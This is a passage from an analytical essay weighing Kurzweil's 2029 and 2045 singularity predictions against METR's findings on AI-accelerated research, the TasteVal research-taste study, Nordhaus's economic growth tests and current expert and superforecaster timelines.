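The acceleration also owes little to cheaper chips, since training compute grew no faster than before. Kurzweil expected the falling price of computing to drive the final approach to the singularity, but the feedback that METR measured runs mainly through software. Cheap computing still matters for running experiments and AI systems, but the date of the singularity can no longer be predicted from its price curve.

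Cotra then extrapolates that if faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again, and each round compounds as the last one did, superintelligence would arrive within a year. She calls this naive, and I agree. METR compared one earlier period with one later one, and two rates aren't enough to distinguish a single step up from an acceleration that continues. Anthropic's computing was also growing throughout, so the result doesn't show whether the loop would run without that growth. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers at Anthropic see early signs of it.

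### Choosing experiments

Research requires deciding which experiments are worth running as well as writing code, and if AI were bad at deciding this, human judgment would become the bottleneck. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested that ability separately from coding. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, the tested model described the experiments it wanted and interpreted the results, while another AI, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each run had 40 hours on one Nvidia H100. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked under the same conditions without AI advice, and the best human attempt on each task set the standard.

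The main measure is how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given score. If an expert needs 20 hours of computing and a model needs 10, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs.

| Measure | Doubling time before December 2025 | Doubling time since |
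|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier | 14 months | 3 months |
| Final score relative to the expert | 14.6 months | 14.6 months |

The two rows can both be right because scores flatten out late in a run. Suppose a score rises by one point each time the computing doubles. A researcher who scores one point higher with the same computing can reach any score with half the computing, and one who scores three points higher needs only an eighth. A modest improvement in results can therefore look like a large gain in efficiency. As in the chess problem, the data accelerate on one scale and not on the other.

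Efficiency is probably the more relevant scale for the feedback loop, because laboratories have limited computing for experiments. But the three-month doubling time is estimated from models spanning less than a year, and its interval is 1.7 to 5 months.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. They had another model sort 540 of the submissions into four classes, from tuning a known recipe to inventing a component not found in the literature. None reached the top class, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The human experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20 percent were tuned recipes, 72 percent combinations of known parts and 8 percent modifications. The AI results seem to support the view that AI can only polish existing methods, but forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

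In these tasks the researcher can always see a score, which makes them easier than real research in an important way. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though four tasks are too few to be sure. The models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from noise. Nobody in the test had to choose which problem to work on, though that choice may be the hardest part of research.

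In the framework of Cunningham and colleagues, the new trend could push the loop past the threshold. A doubling of the compute multiplier every 4.6 index points means about 15 percent more experimental computing per point. Progress would then sustain itself for most plausible values of the other quantities, but only in a laboratory where AI directs every experiment and no money goes to human researchers. If a third of the budget still goes to people, the result holds only in the upper half of the range, and it fails altogether once experiments take more than about 30 percent of spending. The calculation also assumes that results from one chip carry over to clusters of many thousands. I take this as evidence that the exponent could plausibly be above or below 1.

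### Nordhaus's economic tests

A singularity as large as Kurzweil predicts would eventually appear in economic statistics. Nordhaus, who compiled the long history of computing prices, searched those statistics for signs of it in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021).

His argument depends on how easily information technology can replace other things. A hypothetical economy might spend 10 percent of its money on computing, whose output grows by 50 percent a year, and 90 percent on everything else, which grows by 2 percent. Overall growth is then 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 2, or 6.8 percent. If people respond to cheaper computing by raising its share of spending to half, growth rises to 26 percent. If they instead buy only a little more computing and spend the savings on housing and health care, computing's share may fall to 1 percent, and growth falls to about 2.5 percent. Exponential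 progress in one sector can thus add little to overall growth if the sector's share of spending shrinks as it gets cheaper.

The same reasoning applies to production. If computers and other capital can easily replace workers, capital's share of national income should climb toward 100 percent, and growth should accelerate. If capital mostly has to be combined with labor, the supply of workers still limits growth.

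Each version predicts something measurable, and most of Nordhaus's tests came out negative. Neither productivity growth nor wages were accelerating. Capital's share of income had risen, as the hypothesis requires, but much too slowly for the threshold to be close. This was good evidence against a singularity already being under way in the 2010s. It is weaker evidence about 2045, because Nordhaus's data stop before the AI boom and better AI would change the degree to which computers can replace workers.

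His tests might also give a late warning. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI research from the broad ones that matter to the economy. Improvements to an algorithm are easy to check, so AI may get very good at making them while still struggling with work where success is hard to measure. AI research could then accelerate for some time before productivity statistics changed. The statistics might also never change much, in which case benchmark scores would rise rapidly without a singularity in Kurzweil's sense.

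### 2029 and 2045 against current forecasts

Kurzweil's two dates once looked far too early, but they now fall within the normal range of disagreement among forecasters. Comparing his forecasts with others is not straightforward, because they are about different events.

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | A machine passes a strict Turing test | by 2029 |
| Kurzweil | Singularity | 2045 |
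| Expert panel, median | Most of the panel agrees that artificial general intelligence exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters, median | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI Futures Model, median | Superintelligence | mid-2030 |
| AI Futures Model with the TasteVal trend, median | Superintelligence | late 2028 |

The panel figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Under the survey's definition of general intelligence, a system on sale to the public must beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. A machine could pass for human in a long conversation years before it met that definition,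 so a panel member could expect general intelligence in 2050 and still think Kurzweil will win his bet.

The dates are also conditional on the milestone coming before 2100, which the median expert gives an 80 percent chance. If it does, the median expert gives a 25 percent chance that it comes by 2039. Multiplying the medians, which is only approximately valid, gives a chance of about 20 percent by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050. By this estimate, most experts think general intelligence probably won't arrive by 2045, let alone a singularity.

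There is some reason to think the panel's forecasts are too slow. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the experts forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. Their median was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published its result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos. The panel also answered six months before METR reported the acceleration at Anthropic.

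The AI Futures Model, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has the opposite weakness. It simulates AI that improves AI research, so its dates depend heavily on how quickly research judgment improves. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced one parameter in a version that uses the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, and the median date moved forward by a year and a half. The chance that better judgment alone would make each round of progress faster than the last rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this an extrapolation, not a forecast. Because one number from eight tasks changes the results this much, the model is of little use for predicting any particular year.

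Another question in the panel survey, about how much AI will have changed society by 2040, is perhaps the nearest thing to a current forecast of Kurzweil's singularity. It uses a ten-level scale on which credit cards are an example of level 7, electricity of level 8 and agriculture of level 9. Level 10 is a change as large as the rise of human beings. On average, experts gave level 10 an 11 percent chance, and superforecasters gave it 8.5 percent.
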